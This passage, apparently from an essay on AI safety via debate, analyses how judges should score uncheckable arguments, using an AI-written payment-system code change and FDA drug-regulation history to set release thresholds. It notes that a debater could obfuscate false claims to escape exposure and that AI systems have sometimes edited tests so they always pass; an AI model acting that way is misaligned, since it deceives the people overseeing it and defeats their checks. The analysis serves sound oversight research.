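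This difference matters in training. Suppose a debater scores 1 for a claim the judge accepts, –1 for one the judge finds false, and 0 for "not shown". A false claim argued plainly, with a 90 percent chance of exposure, scores –0.8 on average. If the debater obfuscates the argument enough to get "not shown", the claim scores 0. Scoring "not shown" as 0 would therefore reward obfuscation. A penalty would discourage obfuscation, but it would also discourage true claims that lack a checkable argument.

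Developers could score an uncheckable argument as a loss in training and still tell users that the claim was "not shown". The label would give users better information, but it wouldn't undo the penalty's effect on the model.

### A large code change

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use code review as an example of debate. Suppose an AI debater writes a 20,000-line change to a payment system and says the change is safe. The other debater can't find a bug but doubts several parts of the code, so the first offers tests. If the tests cover the code well, the case for safety doesn't depend on any single test. But the judge needs to know that the tests are genuine because, as Li and colleagues note, AI systems have sometimes edited tests so that they always pass.

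After the debate, the judge thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the change is safe. Whether that is enough to release it depends on what the team does with a change it refuses. If releasing an unsafe change does 1,000 units of harm, and the review or the new tests settle the question correctly, the threshold formula for drugs gives the following results.

| What happens after a refusal | Cost of refusing a safe change | Release if the chance it is safe exceeds |
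|---|---|---|
| The team discards the change | 100 | 91% |
| An engineer reviews it by hand | 10 | 99% |
| The AI adds tests and argues again | 1 | 99.9% |

At 95 percent, the team should release the change only if the alternative is to throw it away. A strict rule does little harm when a refusal leads to a second look that takes little effort. The FDA's critics worried mostly about cases like the first row, in which a company gave up or patients went without a drug for years.

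But if new tests in the second look clear only 60 percent of safe changes and the team discards the rest, refusing a safe change loses about 41 units on average, and the threshold falls to 96 percent. How strict the rule should be therefore depends partly on how many true claims have a stable argument for the AI to find.

The team also has options between full release and refusal. Seidman described American drug regulation as close to all or nothing, and reported several proposals to change that. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wanted a period of "conditional release" for some drugs once there was reasonable evidence of safety. Only approved doctors could have used such a drug, and only for approved purposes, while researchers gathered evidence about its effectiveness. Wardell suggested releasing drugs earlier to doctors and institutions equipped to monitor them.

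A software team could do something similar by giving the change to 1 percent of users and reversing it automatically if something breaks. If that limits the harm to 10 units, and the team would otherwise discard a change worth 100 units, the trial release is worthwhile whenever the change has more than a 9 percent chance of working.

Trial releases are good at catching common, obvious faults. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 users. Drug trials could easily have missed the severe injuries from practolol in much the same way. Reversing the change also won't recover passwords that it has already leaked. The team could release the parts that control the display and have an engineer review the parts that handle passwords and payments.

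The AI might instead warn that the change contains a security hole without being able to say where, perhaps because the code resembles thousands of programs that had one. A judge who gives no credit to uncheckable arguments would have to disregard this warning too. The change would then have been shown to be neither safe nor unsafe, and the team would still have to decide what to do.

Barnes and Christiano wanted a method to draw out everything a model knows, partly so that supervisors would learn about the consequences of a dangerous plan. Ngo thought this asked too much of debate, since even cooperative people can't put all their knowledge into words. He would be satisfied with reliable access to part of it, and argued that preventing a catastrophe requires only reasoning good enough to detect one. On that view, false rejections do the most harm when they suppress warnings. But a warning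 can be useful without winning a debate, because at the costs in the table, an engineer's review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious hole is above about 1 percent.
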